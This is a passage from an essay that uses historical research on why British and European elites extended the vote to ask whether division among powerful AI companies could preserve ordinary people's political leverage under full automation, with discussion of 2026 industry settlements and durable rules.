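Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, explain why elites might widen the vote without any threat from those excluded from it. Before Britain's reforms, some constituencies had as few as 100 voters, and politicians won by handing out favours to voters who could be swayed. The rest of the elite helped to pay for these favours but got none. With many more voters, the favours each could receive became too small to win elections, so politicians had to offer things that benefited everyone, such as clean water. If more than half of the elite had been getting no favours, a majority of it gained from widening the vote.

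Division within the elite is essential to this account, which fits how British governments spent their money. Local authorities' share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, much of it for sewers, water and paved roads, while spending on poor relief fell as a share of the economy. Richer people had good reason to want sewers. Cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831–32, and an official report of 1838 warned that epidemics spread from London's poor east end to the west. Lizzeri and Persico call their explanation complementary to the one based on fear of revolt.

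The closest historical match for the leverage hypothesis is a third idea, that one faction of the elite brings in new voters to strengthen itself against another. Acemoglu and Robinson consider this idea less important. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck tested versions of all these ideas on a single vote, the second reading of the reform bill, which the House of Commons passed by 302 to 301 on March 22, 1831. They compared each MP's vote with the riots, petitions and public meetings in his constituency, and with what he stood to gain or lose.

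Petitions and peaceful campaigning mattered more than fear of urban riots, and rural riots had no measurable effect on the vote. Self-interest also mattered, as MPs were more likely to support the bill if their county was due to gain seats. The majority was only one, so each of these influences was large enough to have decided the result. Riots may have had more effect on the 1831 election that followed. The same economists' 2015 study found that nearby unrest made voters much more likely to choose a reformer.

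Across Europe, fear of revolution looks more important. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* covers 1820 to 1938 and uses revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each elite felt. It finds strong support for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, and some evidence that wars also widened voting rights.

These explanations predict different things about full automation:

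- If fear of revolt was decisive, people lose their leverage when machines can put down any revolt, however divided the powerful are.
- If elites wanted better public services, leverage lasts while the rich share problems with everyone else that politicians will solve only for a large electorate. Educating workers would no longer be such a problem, but a dangerous AI system might be, since it could harm its owners as well as everyone else.
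- If factions were looking for supporters, leverage lasts as long as votes decide who governs.

Gary Cox, Adriane Fresh and Sebastian Saiegh add a further motive in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, arguing that the Whigs introduced the 1832 reform mainly to restrain the executive. An AI company that feared a president with a robot army would have the same aim. It might try to strengthen Congress, which could help voters, or form a council of companies, which would not. Their wider group of theories, in which elites share the vote because they need other people's money for public projects, gives much less hope, because an elite that owned the machines could pay for those projects itself.

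We cannot tell from history which of these predictions is right, because every country in these studies needed workers and soldiers. Even the people who petitioned peacefully in 1831 could have stopped work or rioted later. Aidt and Franck's results show that MPs responded to petitions, but not whether they would have responded to petitioners who had no other way to put pressure on them.

### What the contests of 2026 can tell about a later time

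Today's rivals compete in conditions that favour the public. Elections work, courts can block a president's orders, and companies need both staff and customers. Any gains ordinary people now get from division among the powerful may be mostly due to these conditions, and if such division doesn't help them even now, it probably won't without these conditions.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that division could give people leverage even without labour. If it could, they would expect to see a clear success in today's conditions 80% of the time. If it could not, they would still expect one 70% of the time, because elections and the need for workers would produce it anyway. A success should then raise their confidence only slightly, from 50% to 53%:

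(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.53

A failure should lower it to 40%:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40

The exact numbers are invented, but failure counts for more whenever success was likely either way.

But the failure in Congress has other explanations, including how few voters ranked AI as their top concern. If tens of millions of people lost their jobs to machines, AI would become most voters' main concern, and this might happen while elections still worked and some employers still needed workers. Popular leverage might therefore grow for some years before it declined.

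Residents won the town votes on data centres because the law gave them the decision. They did not threaten to strike, and the developers hardly needed their labour. The votes are therefore better evidence than the staff revolt of what might happen if human labour were no longer needed. But division among AI companies had little to do with the result, and human officials still had to carry it out.

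Oil states would allow a more direct test. Among states where rulers had equally little to fear from revolt, researchers could check whether ordinary citizens did better when the ruling family or party was divided than when it was united. If they did, that would suggest that division among rulers helps citizens even where rulers hardly depend on taxing them. The test would still be imperfect, because even the richest oil state needs people to work as guards.

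### If the rivals settle, and what might bind them

Division among the rivals helps the public only while it lasts, and by September 2026 some of them were moving closer together. Yildirim reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating on safety for several weeks and were reportedly setting up a standards body, and that OpenAI was backing two bipartisan bills to require independent audits of developers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. The White House accord later that month brought more of the industry together, on voluntary terms.

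A settlement of this kind can give people much of what they want, since most Americans favour outside standards for AI companies. It also leaves them with fewer rivals to play off against each other if they later want more. The companies hardly needed to settle anything on data centres. OpenAI is one of the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to work with local politicians on data centre standards from 2027 to prevent moratoriums. Very few groups might matter in an automated economy, which would make it easier for them to reach a private bargain.

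People could try to protect themselves by turning the leverage they have now into lasting rules. As Acemoglu and Robinson argue about the vote, a payment that the powerful can stop is worth less than a power they cannot easily take back. The Texas permit pause shows how quickly a concession can disappear when it depends on one official's order.

Even a law can be repealed. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back once people have it. They argue that excluding people becomes difficult after parties have formed, but it might be easy under full automation. *The Intelligence Curse* also objects to relying on institutions, arguing that they are unlikely to be stable on their own. It recommends spreading technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful for as long as possible. That would delay full automation's effects on politics, but would help little if machines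 eventually do everything better.

The rules most likely to last may be those that protect the powerful from one another. A company has little reason to defend a tax that pays for everyone's income, but it has a strong reason to defend a ban on any rival or president secretly controlling the army's AI systems, because it could be the first victim. Ordinary people would benefit from that ban too, and they could press for it while companies still need their work and politicians still need their votes.
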